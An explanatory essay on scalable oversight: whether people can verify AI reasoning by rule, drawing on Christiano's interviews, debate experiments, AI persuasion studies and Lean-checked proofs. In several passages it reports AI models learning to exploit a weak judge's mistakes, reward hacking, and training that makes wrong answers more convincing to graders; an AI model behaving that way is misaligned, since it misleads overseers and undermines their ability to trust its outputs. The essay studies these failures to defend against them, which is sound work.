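# Checking AI arguments by rule: can people verify a superintelligent system's reasoning without understanding every step?

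## What does it mean to check an argument without understanding it?

An argument is a set of premises and steps offered in support of a conclusion. Most people assess an argument by trying to follow it. Mathematicians and computer scientists also use another method, in which they decide in advance which kinds of step to allow. Anyone, or a simple program, can then test whether an argument contains only those kinds of step. A person running the test can know far less than the author. This method interests researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, because AI systems may eventually produce arguments that no person can follow. If the test still worked on such arguments, people could rely on some of a system's conclusions without having to trust the system or resist its eloquence.

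Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, described the difficulty in a 2018 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. In his example, an AI system recommends a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an inscrutable argument about physics. The people in charge can approve the design and see whether it turns out well, or they can refuse because they do not understand the argument and permanently give up a large range of things the system could have done for them.

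People handle many things they do not understand by signing off and watching the results. Christiano seriously doubts that this is safe here. Someone who trains a system on results has to pick a result that is easy to measure, such as a company's profit, and then ignores how the system gets there. In a later interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he added that waiting longer to grade a decision makes the grading easier but gives a system more room to manipulate the measurements. He also described a harsher form of the dilemma, in which an algorithm's outputs are unusually likely to be valuable and also unusually likely to lead to disaster, in both cases for reasons its owner cannot see. The owner must either accept some chance of disaster by using the outputs or leave the value to competitors.

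All this would matter less if people could trust the system to try to do what they want. Christiano defines the alignment problem as the problem of building such systems. Ordinary training may not produce them. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported on experiments in which people argued physics questions before human judges. Their report, *Debate update*, warned that when nobody knows the right answer, training is likely to reward answers that sound plausible to supervisors over answers the system has better grounds for.

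### Persuasion, understanding and checking

Besides understanding an argument or taking it on faith, people can check it by rule. The accelerator example seems to leave out this third option, and people tend to confuse it with the other two in everyday speech.

An argument persuades someone when it leads them to believe its conclusion, and a fluent speaker can persuade people with a bad argument. Understanding an argument means seeing why its conclusion holds. A physicist who understood the accelerator design, for example, could say what would go wrong if the magnets were weaker. Checking an argument, in the sense used here, means confirming that every step follows one of a list of rules that people agreed on beforehand. A schoolchild can check a long division line by line without knowing why long division works.

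Researchers also use the term "legibility" for how easily a person can follow and assess a piece of reasoning. Legible reasoning can still be wrong, and readers may miss a mistake in it because the rest is so easy to follow.

In 2018, Christiano hoped for something closer to understanding. He wanted people to reward a decision because they could see why it was good, and he thought they might get there through debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. He compared the judge to an intelligent person, practised at judging debates, who knows no calculus and has to decide between two quantum physicists who disagree about an accelerator experiment. This person could not form a reasonable model of calculus during the debate, let alone of quantum mechanics. Christiano told 80,000 Hours that he could imagine the process working but found it intimidating. Someone who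 only checks an argument against rules has a much smaller job, because she does not have to form any picture of the physics or decide which physicist is more believable, but she also learns something narrower.

### A derivation in nonsense words

An inference rule is a stated pattern that defines which conclusions a person may draw from which premises. One of the oldest, called *modus ponens*, lets a person infer B from A and "if A then B". The example below applies it to sentences that mean nothing.

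1. The blick norves. (premise)
2. If the blick norves, then the marn spandles. (premise)
3. If the marn spandles, then no dax quibs. (premise)
4. The marn spandles. (from lines 1 and 2)
5. No dax quibs. (from lines 4 and 3)

To check line 4, a reader looks up the two lines it cites. Line 2 has the form "if A then B". The words in the place of A are "the blick norves", which match line 1. The words in the place of B are "the marn spandles", which match line 4. So line 4 passes, and line 5 passes by the same comparison with lines 4 and 3. The reader doesn't need to know what a blick is, because the check only compares strings of words, which a short program can do.

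The same comparison catches mistakes. Suppose someone starts from line 2 and "the marn spandles" and concludes that the blick norves. The step fails because the words match the B part of line 2 when they should match the A part. Many people accept this step in ordinary language: if it rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; so it rained. But the street could be wet because someone washed a car. The checker is also stricter than a sensible reader. If line 4 had read "the marn is spandling", a person would have accepted it as meaning the same thing, but a program that only compares words would reject it. An author who wants an argument to pass has to write out every step in the fixed form.

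Length is not much of an obstacle to this kind of checking. An argument of a million lines requires the same comparison a million times. Proof assistants, the programs mathematicians use to check formal proofs, do this with a larger set of rules. We can trust the result because of a short induction. Suppose the premises are true, and suppose every line before line *n* is true. The rule never leads from truths to a falsehood, so line *n* is also true. The same reasoning applies to every line, including the last.

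Christiano described a looser version of this on the AXRP podcast. He imagined an AI system that holds a stock of facts and applies inference rules to derive new ones, while a person follows along. The person can evaluate what the system proposes at step *n* much more easily if they can see the facts it had after *n* − 1 steps. They still have to think about each new fact, while the checker of the nonsense derivation only has to match words, but both come to trust the conclusion by checking one step at a time.

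### What the rules leave open

If "the blick norves" means "the magnets stay cold", "the marn spandles" means "the beam stays in its ring", and "no dax quibs" means "no radiation reaches the control room", lines 4 and 5 still pass, because the check never used the meaning. An engineer would still refuse to sign. Whether the magnets stay cold depends on the refrigeration, and someone has to read a thermometer to find out. Line 3 is false for a ring without shielding, because charged particles give off radiation as magnets bend their path, even when the beam stays in the ring. Even if the engineer fixed both problems, so that line 5 was correctly derived and true, it would cover only the control room, and the people who asked for the argument presumably wanted to know whether the machine was safe for everyone near it.

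Anyone who wants to rely on an argument needs to know whether its steps follow, whether its premises are true, and whether its conclusion is the one they needed. Inference rules can be used to check only the steps.

The rules can also require an argument for each premise. This often helps, but the new arguments have premises of their own, and the chain has to end somewhere, usually in something that a person or an instrument observed. Christiano gives the example of the height of the Eiffel Tower, which no one can work out by breaking the question into simpler ones. Someone has to go and look or, he adds, run an impractical simulation of the Earth's entire history.

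The question about the conclusion is also hard to settle by rule, but for a different reason. People start with a wish in ordinary language, such as "make it safe", and have to turn it into a specification, which is the exact statement that a proof or test is meant to establish (line 5 is an example). A rule can confirm that an argument establishes the specification, but not that the specification matches the wish, because nobody stated the wish in a form to which the rule applies.

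Despite these limits, the check is very useful because it reduces what a person has to trust from a million lines to the premises, the last line and the rules. She may be able to read all of those in an afternoon.

### Provers, checkers and judges

Computer scientists call the party that produces the argument the prover. Here it is usually an AI system. The checker, usually called the verifier in computer science, is the person or program that decides whether the argument obeys the rules. A judge, such as Christiano's listener who doesn't know calculus, uses judgement instead of a mechanical test. The judge may be a human or a model that stands in for one.

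A checking method is sound if it rejects false conclusions, either always or with high probability. It is complete if every true conclusion in the intended range has some argument that the method accepts. A checker who knew only *modus ponens* and started from true premises would be sound but far from complete. From "every blick norves" and "Tib is a blick" it follows that Tib norves, but she can't derive this with her one rule, because neither sentence has the form "if A then B". She needs more rules, and she has to make sure that each new rule is as safe as the first.

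It is easy to make a check complete or sound if it doesn't have to be both. An official who approves every accelerator design runs a complete check with no soundness, while one who approves nothing runs a perfectly sound check. The two options in Christiano's example are close to these extremes. People would like a check that rejects the bad designs and accepts most of the good ones, including those that none of the officials understand. Checkability is the extent to which a checker weaker than the prover can establish that an argument is correct.

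### Two ways of knowing

Whether a true conclusion has an acceptable argument depends a good deal on how someone came to know it. Barnes and Christiano hypothesise that there are broadly two ways to know things. One is reasoning step by step about what follows from what, as in logic and computation. The other is generalising from data, as when someone recognises a pattern after seeing many examples.

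When knowledge is derived step by step, the steps more or less form an argument for it. Some older AI programs, called expert systems, worked entirely this way. Their builders wrote down a large collection of facts and reasoning rules, and the program combined the facts by applying the rules. A checker who had the rules could in principle repeat every step. Expert systems never achieved what their most ambitious advocates hoped for, and neural networks now attract most of the interest. Training adjusts a vast number of a network's internal values until its outputs are good. The result is learned reasoning, which follows patterns that the model acquired in training and that nobody wrote down as rules. Christiano told AXRP that his fact-deriving system was a very unrealistic way for an AI to work.

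Christiano gives the example of an AI system that has sent a hundred billion emails. It may well be better than any person at predicting which wording will get a reply, but it is not clear what argument it could give for its prediction. The prediction rests on an enormous number of past emails and whatever the system learned from them, not on a premise about the recipient from which the answer follows by *modus ponens*. Similarly, an image classifier might learn that a certain kind of curve often belongs to a book. Christiano thinks this could be put into words, but that the description would become considerably longer.

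People have knowledge like this too. Barnes and Christiano observe that experts are justified in being 90 per cent confident of an answer far more often than they could write out, in a reasonable time, an argument for that confidence whose every step a layperson could verify. One reason is that experts think with concepts the layperson lacks, and an argument that is short in those concepts becomes very long without them. The other is that experts often trust their concepts from experience, without ever having derived them from anything simpler. So even an honest expert may have to construct an argument for the layperson that is quite unlike the thinking that produced the answer.

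The success of proof in mathematics does not settle the matter for AI, mainly because a checker can examine only the argument she receives. If a system's best conclusions rest on learned patterns, she may receive no argument she can accept, even though the conclusions are correct. Her method is then sound but badly incomplete where the system is most useful. Researchers disagree about how often this will happen. Christiano told AXRP that more optimistic researchers tend to expect AI systems to think quickly but in ways people can follow. He agrees that such thinking would be very powerful, more so than most people believe, and works on the cases where it is not enough.

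People could do without conclusions that come with no checkable argument. This is a milder form of the refusal in the accelerator example, and it raises the question of competitiveness, or whether a safer method yields systems about as capable and cheap as the unsafe alternative. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, distinguishes training competitiveness, which is whether a team with a reasonable lead could build a system the safer way without losing that lead, from performance competitiveness, which is whether the finished system can do the work that people want advanced AI for. He also considers doing nothing as a proposal and calls it unacceptable because, although it causes no catastrophe directly, it doesn't change what would have happened anyway.

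How competitive a checking method must be depends partly on how people behave. Christiano said in 2018 that competitive pressure was in some sense the only reason there was a problem, because nobody can go slowly while others don't. He added that perhaps a third of the problem would remain even without rivals, because people want to be richer next year. By his account, others in the field think people will accept aligned systems that are a little slower or less clever, because they don't want to destroy the world, but he is much less willing to count on this. If people do accept such systems, a checking method can reject a fair number of true conclusions and still be competitive enough to use. Experiments can measure how much capability is lost this way.

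## Why is a convincing argument not enough?

Someone who cannot check an argument can still notice whether it convinces her. Being convinced is usually some evidence that the claim is true, because true claims tend to have better arguments behind them than false ones. The strength of that evidence depends on how often arguments for true claims convince her compared with arguments for false ones.

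Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 claims to a user, and 100 are true. Before she hears any argument, she should give each claim a 10 per cent probability of being true, which statisticians call the prior probability. If the system's arguments convince her of 95 per cent of the true claims and 5 per cent of the false ones, she ends up believing 95 true claims and 45 false ones. If a claim has convinced her, the probability that it is true is 95 out of 140, or 68 per cent.

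Now suppose the system gets better at arguing and convinces her of 90 per cent of the false claims. She believes the same 95 true claims but also 810 false ones, so the probability that a claim she believes is true is 95 out of 905, or about 10.5 per cent. She feels as sure as she did before, but her conviction is now almost no evidence that a claim is true.

Both results come from Bayes' theorem. If *p* is the prior probability, *t* the rate at which true claims convince and *f* the rate at which false claims convince, then the probability that a convincing claim is true is

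*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

For a given prior, the probability that a convincing claim is true depends only on the ratio of *t* to *f*, which is 19 in the first case and about 1.06 in the second. With a prior of 10 per cent, a convincing claim is more likely to be false than true if *f* is above about 10.6 per cent.

### How optimisation raises the second rate

A system can raise *f* by writing many drafts and sending the best one. Suppose each draft of an argument for a false claim has a 5 per cent chance of convincing the listener, independently of the other drafts, and the system can predict which drafts will work. If it writes 45 drafts, the chance that at least one would convince the listener is 1 − 0.95<sup>45</sup>, or 90 per cent. Extra drafts help true claims too, but only slightly, because those already convince the listener 95 per cent of the time. A convincing claim is then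 about 11 per cent likely to be true. Real drafts resemble each other, so a real system would need more of them, but writing more drafts would still raise *f*.

Researchers already use this procedure. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) described work at the AI company Anthropic in which a language model wrote several arguments and the researchers kept the one that most swayed an AI judge. They also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for winning and so makes the behavior that led to wins more common.

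Training on human approval can have a similar effect even when nobody sets out to make a model persuasive. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that such training could make a model's wrong answers more convincing to the people grading them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises later work with mixed results. In one experiment from 2026, researchers trained debating models with a weaker model as the judge. Accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. In another, training through debate led to less reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the intended task) than a standard method in which an AI system grades the answers.

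### AI systems against expert persuaders

The second calculation describes a near-term problem only if AI systems are good at persuading people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

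| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All 56 elite debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for coaching, where they practised against the AI system that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI system still kept a lead over this group.

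In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave each participant a £1 bonus. An AI system or a professional canvasser then tried to persuade them to give some of it to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI system increased it by 21.3 pence.

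The AI systems' advantage seems to come largely from how much they wrote. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

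Participants were also bad at noticing inaccurate claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot.

These are correlations, and a policy proposal isn't simply true or false, so the experiments don't measure *t* and *f* directly. But they suggest that people respond to how much information an argument appears to contain, and a system can produce apparent information for a false conclusion as well as a true one. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on political attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

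### Are people really so easy to persuade?

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at the French research organisation CNRS, thinks people greatly overrate human gullibility. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued from evolution that communication lasts only if both sides benefit from it on average. If listeners routinely lost out by believing what they heard, they would evolve to stop listening. Humans rely on communication for almost everything, so he infers that they must be fairly good at judging whom and what to believe. He thinks people now go wrong mainly by rejecting accurate information. Most people who are hesitant about vaccines, for example, have heard the correct account somewhere and didn't accept it.

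Mercier applies the same reasoning to AI. He says the obstacle to mass persuasion is attention. An extra thousand articles on a topic achieve nothing if nobody reads them, and a complicated case may need a whole book, which will attract only a few readers who already have strong views. When his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that persuasiveness might level off not far above that of the most persuasive people today, Mercier agreed. *AGI disagreements and misconceptions* (Wiblin and Rodriguez, 2025) later summarized his view as being that even superhuman AI won't be that persuasive. Mercier cautioned that he knows little about language models.

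The newer experiments partly support him. In the first two studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, the most persuasive individual, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI systems. The gap is clear, but neither the debater nor the AI systems could make people believe just anything, and most of the effect was gone within a year. The participants had also agreed to take part in a paid study, so the AI systems did not have to compete for their attention.

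But Mercier makes an exception for personal conversation. He assumes that a philosopher such as Peter Singer would persuade far more of his readers if he could talk to each of them and answer their objections. He doubts only that this could happen on a large scale, but an AI system can talk individually to everyone who is willing.

The protections Mercier describes are also weaker for the people deciding on the accelerator design. They can't ignore the system's argument, because their job is to consider it. Mercier expects people to stop listening to sources that mislead them, but here they might not find out that they were misled until after they had built the machine. His best evidence that people respond sensibly to arguments comes from short logical and mathematical problems. Participants started out confident in a wrong answer and changed their minds quite easily once someone showed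 them the right one. They could see for themselves that the demonstration worked, but the people judging the accelerator can't do this with the system's argument.

### One adviser or two opposed debaters

Researchers have tried to reproduce the position of such a judge. They compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears only one adviser. They often assign that adviser to argue for the wrong answer in half the cases. If debate works, a false argument becomes less convincing because an opponent with the same knowledge can attack it.

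Bowman reported an early test in which people played every role. The questions were about short stories that take 20 to 45 minutes to read. The debaters had read the story, while the judge saw only the excerpts they chose to quote. Judges chose between two answers and eventually reached about 84 per cent accuracy, roughly 10 points more than with a single adviser. The debates were also 68 per cent as long as the sessions with one adviser, because judges in those sessions had to ask many more questions to avoid missing something. But even after months of practice, the judges confidently chose the wrong answer on 6 or 7 per cent of the questions.

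In 2024, Khan and colleagues repeated the hidden-story experiment with language models as debaters. Carro and colleagues report that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the results. Kenton and colleagues then tested debates in which the judge could see everything the debaters saw, and debate did not consistently do better than a judge who answered alone. Some of the earlier benefit may therefore have come from debaters finding the right passage for the judge.

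A single adviser is a poor substitute in these experiments. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the judges' errors in human consultancies to the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 comparison in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. This fits the calculation above, because a judge who always agrees with an adviser who is wrong half the time will be right half the time.

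More recent experiments examine what judges believed beforehand. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after a debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent after a conversation with one adviser. Judges with mainstream initial beliefs did worst when the adviser disagreed with them, with their accuracy falling from 65.5 to 52.6 per cent.

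Carro and colleagues chose ten unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a capable language model. Neither had access to hidden information, so their advantage over the judges was expertise. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while a single adviser produced no improvement (51.3 per cent before and 48.8 per cent after). The comparison with a single adviser is encouraging, but 57.6 per cent is not far above the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. When the researchers combined several judges' answers by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

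Weaker AI models benefited less reliably from debate. When researchers gave the model judges no particular starting belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after debate. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, although a difference of that size could be due to chance.

### When a judge can use a critic

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. They also compare debate with a single adviser more fairly, because no model has to defend an answer that someone else picked. One model solves a programming problem or an abstract visual puzzle, a second copy of it agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the first model argues for its own solution without a critic.

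Debate helped in three of the five pairings of models and made no measurable difference in the other two. The improvement in the main tests was 14 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to spotting correct and incorrect solutions. It came mainly from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge tested the critic's claims. A critic might name an input on which a program fails, for example, and the judge could work through that input. In the unsuccessful pairings, judges checked much less once a critic had argued its case, and treated its disagreement as testimony to summarise. The overall gap in ability between debater and judge does not explain the results, because debate helped with both a large gap and a small one. In one successful pairing, the debater could solve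 62.5 per cent of the puzzles by itself and the judge 12.5 per cent. In another, the figures for programming problems were 73.7 and 65.2 per cent. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but the pattern suggests that two opposed arguments help mainly when they give the judge something to check.

This matters for Christiano's imagined judge, who knows no calculus and must settle a dispute between two quantum physicists. The judges in Bowman's experiment lacked facts, which the debaters could supply by quoting the story. He noted that a long enough debate would quote the whole story, so the judge could just read it. But quoting can't supply the calculus that Christiano's judge lacks. If one physicist can reduce the disagreement to a sum she can do, she may still decide correctly. Otherwise, she has to choose the one who sounds more believable. Bowman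 concedes that his method fails on any question where the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for a human judge. He also suspects that people may have blind spots that training can't remove.

### Should people ignore arguments they cannot assess?

A judge in this position could decide not to let any argument change her mind. The blogger Scott Alexander defends this policy in his 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*.

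As a young man, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around his own theories, and found him obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and found those obviously correct too. He changed his mind again when he read the replies to the rebuttals, and went back and forth for several more rounds. He stopped only after reading other cranks, who were almost as convincing as Velikovsky but contradicted each other. One traced Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis, and another to a change in the Earth's orbit. They could not all be right, so he concluded that he could not trust his own feeling of conviction in this field.

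His reasoning is the calculation above with *t* equal to *f*. If false arguments convince him as often as true ones, a convincing argument should not change his probability that its conclusion is true. He therefore accepts what professors of archaeology believe, even when he can't find the flaw in a clever argument against it. He does this only in fields that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments. He thinks people who are easier to out-argue are right to do it more widely, since otherwise any politician or swindler could talk them into anything.

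Alexander admits that the policy has drawbacks. Someone who ignores arguments is stuck with whatever she believed before, and he points out that in some circles the strange-sounding claim is that astrology doesn't work. If the human judges in Carro and colleagues' debates had all ignored the debaters, their accuracy would have stayed at 41.3 per cent. If everyone followed the policy, society would also struggle to correct its basic mistakes, because only people who take strange arguments seriously can discover that something everyone believes is wrong. Alexander is glad that such people exist, although he thinks they are also more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky.

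Alexander can defer to archaeologists who have spent their lives on the subject, but when an AI system knows more than any human expert, there may be no human authority to defer to. Ignoring the system's arguments then means rejecting the accelerator design and the 100 true claims among the 1,000 in the first example.

A check by rule could recover some of the true claims. Suppose a checker accepts only half of the true claims, because the others have no argument in the required form, but lets through just one false claim in a thousand. Given 100 true claims and 900 false ones, she accepts on average 50 true claims and 0.9 false ones, so a claim that passes is about 98 per cent likely to be true. She misses the other 50 true claims, but as long as the rules are sound, the system can't raise the error rate by writing more drafts or arguing more fluently.

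## What can a machine-checked proof guarantee?

To let almost no false claims through, a checker needs rules that never lead from truths to a falsehood. Mathematicians have the best-tested set of such rules. In a formal proof, every step follows one of these rules, including steps that a textbook would skip as obvious. Proof assistants such as Lean check these proofs. Leonardo de Moura began Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, and OpenAI now uses it to check proofs that its models write.

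### How Lean checks a proof

A user gives Lean a formal statement, which is the claim written in Lean's language, and a proof, which can come from a mathematician, a search program or a language model. A fairly small program called the kernel then checks whether the proof establishes the statement. Here is the earlier derivation about blicks and daxes in Lean, with `Blick` standing for "the blick norves", `Marn` for "the marn spandles" and `NoDax` for "no dax quibs".

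```lean
theorem no_dax_quibs (Blick Marn NoDax : Prop)
    (h1 : Blick)
    (h2 : Blick → Marn)
    (h3 : Marn → NoDax) : NoDax := by
  have h4 : Marn := h2 h1
  exact h3 h4
```

The first line names the theorem and introduces three propositions without defining their meaning. The next three lines name the premises `h1`, `h2` and `h3`, and the arrow means "if … then". The conclusion, `NoDax`, comes after the last colon on the fourth line. The proof starts after `:= by`, and everything before that is the statement. The fifth line applies `h2` to `h1` and calls the result `h4`. The last line applies `h3` to `h4`, which gives the conclusion.

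Lean treats a proof of "if A then B" as a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Applying *modus ponens* means giving that function an input, and the kernel only has to check that the input has the right type, much as a payroll program checks that a date field doesn't contain a surname. If someone wrote `h2 h4` to get from the marn back to the blick, the kernel would reject it, because `h2` takes a proof of `Blick` and `h4` is a proof of `Marn`.

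People rarely write long proofs at this level of detail themselves. They use tactics, which are programs that search for the missing steps, and increasingly they use AI systems. Nobody has to trust these tools, because the kernel tests the finished proof from scratch. The kernel has no information about who wrote the proof or why. In the earlier example, a system that wrote 45 drafts of an argument for a false claim had a 90 per cent chance of convincing its listener. No number of drafts will get a proof of a false statement past the kernel, provided the rules are consistent and the kernel applies them correctly.

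The maintainers of one project on Reservoir, the directory of Lean packages, accept work from AI agents and run the kernel on every contribution, so that even an adversarial agent "cannot poison the library". This keeps out false proofs, but an agent could still add a definition with a misleading name. Reservoir's *Tau Ceti* describes another library, in which AI systems write all the mathematics while people direct and review the plans.

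### Proofs too long for anyone to read

Long before language models existed, mathematicians argued about proofs that no one had read in full. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. They showed that a smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. A computer then spent more than a thousand hours confirming that no smallest counterexample could contain any of them, a calculation nobody could repeat by hand.

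The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through all of it and see that it works. Tymoczko imagined a Martian genius called Simon who at first publishes ordinary proofs. Later, Simon says only that he has verified a result and that the proof is too long to include. The other Martians trust him enough to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer had the same form. He granted that people have good evidence that computers are reliable. But because this is evidence about machines, he concluded that belief in the theorem now rested partly on experiment.

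In the same year, the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked formal proofs that programs are correct. They said mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process. Colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use the theorem in their own work, which exposes mistakes. They argued that nobody would do this for a formal proof about a program, because it is so long and boring. In their view, a computer printing "verified" would not give people the same grounds for confidence.

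Later formal proofs answered part of both objections. In 1997, Neil Robertson and three colleagues published a simpler proof of the four colour theorem, which still relied on a computer search. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a formal version of the proof, about 60,000 lines long, in the proof assistant Coq, since renamed Rocq. Thomas Hales had meanwhile used heavy computation to prove the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. After years of work, a panel of referees reported that they were 99 per cent certain of his proof but could not check all of it. Hales then led a project that finished formalising it in 2014.

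People can accept Gonthier's theorem without working through the 60,000 lines of his proof. Those who doubted Appel and Haken had to trust a program written for one problem, whereas Gonthier's proof was checked by a kernel that many people use for unrelated work. The social process that De Millo and colleagues described now applies to the kernel, and a sceptic can write a second one and run the proof again. Simon offered no comparable check. Tymoczko is still right that believing a computer ran properly is an empirical belief, but so is believing that a referee was paying attention.

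The formal proofs do not help people learn from a result. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the proof could help the field after serious rewriting.

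### Proofs by AI systems in 2026

The Navier–Stokes proof came between two larger releases. Earlier, on 1 August, OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science in a 249-page document. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), each came with a formal proof that a machine could recheck. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the company's staff helped to formalise the proofs and took responsibility for their correctness.

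On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that the model that generated them had worked on roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, promised Lean proofs for "many" of the results, with more to follow.

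*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share with a complete Lean proof at 42 per cent. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave the figure as about 42 per cent of the main results. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* put the number at 300, which is 42 per cent of the 722 manuscripts. But 42 per cent of the 372 families would be only about 156, so it is unclear what the percentage refers to. Either way, more than half of the release had no complete formal proof.

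OpenAI cautioned that some of the unformalised results could contain problems. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a sign error had invalidated the central argument of one and a construction that the other two used. The company also revised 14 more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says an internal audit found the errors, while Infobae's November report says outside experts did. A kernel readily catches a wrong sign, but only after someone has formalised the argument, which takes a lot of work.

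Mathematicians have since checked only a small part of the collection. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory. According to Infobae, he found seven of them relevant, and only one had a formal proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious. He was worried about the results without Lean proofs.

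The best-checked result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how regularly the primes are spaced. OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof that the function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues report that someone outside the company repeated the Lean check. A second manuscript gives a weaker bound of 11/12. In *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, kwnorton reports that on 22 October Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech believed this manuscript was correct, although he and others were still reviewing it.

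### When Lean proves the wrong statement

Leech and colleagues wrote that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in the release matched the problems they were supposed to express. The kernel can't check this, so a person has to read each statement and judge whether it has the intended meaning.

Even familiar symbols can have unexpected meanings. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so that subtraction always has an answer. For example, 2 − 3 = 0. If a bank wants to prove that withdrawals never overdraw an account, someone might write the claim as "balance − withdrawal ≥ 0" with natural numbers. Lean will accept a one-line proof, but the theorem holds even for a withdrawal of a million pounds from an empty account.

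A milder mismatch occurred in late 2025, when Aristotle, an AI system built by the company Harmonic, solved a version of a problem credited to the mathematician Paul Erdős with a proof in Lean. The problem asks whether all large enough whole numbers are sums of certain powers, and Erdős had posed it in more than one form. Aristotle's proof was correct, but it settled the easier form, which allows the zeroth power of each base, always equal to 1. A version published in 1996 also asked what happens when small powers are excluded, and that harder question remained open. The formal statement also contained a typo, but this did not cause the mismatch, and a proof of the corrected statement followed.

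The Navier–Stokes proof has a different kind of mismatch, between its English manuscript and its Lean version. Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, showed that the two proofs differ. Reed (2026), in *Anders Hansen spots m+4 to m+5 shift in Openai Navier-stokes Proof Error*, locates the discrepancy in Lemma 8.6, where *m* + 4 became *m* + 5. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that OpenAI confirmed the discrepancy and that finding it took two weeks of detailed checking. The discrepancy does not make either proof wrong. If the final theorem in Lean correctly states the problem, the Lean proof establishes it regardless of the English lemma. But a Lean proof that proceeds differently does not support the 166-page English manuscript that mathematicians are trying to learn from.

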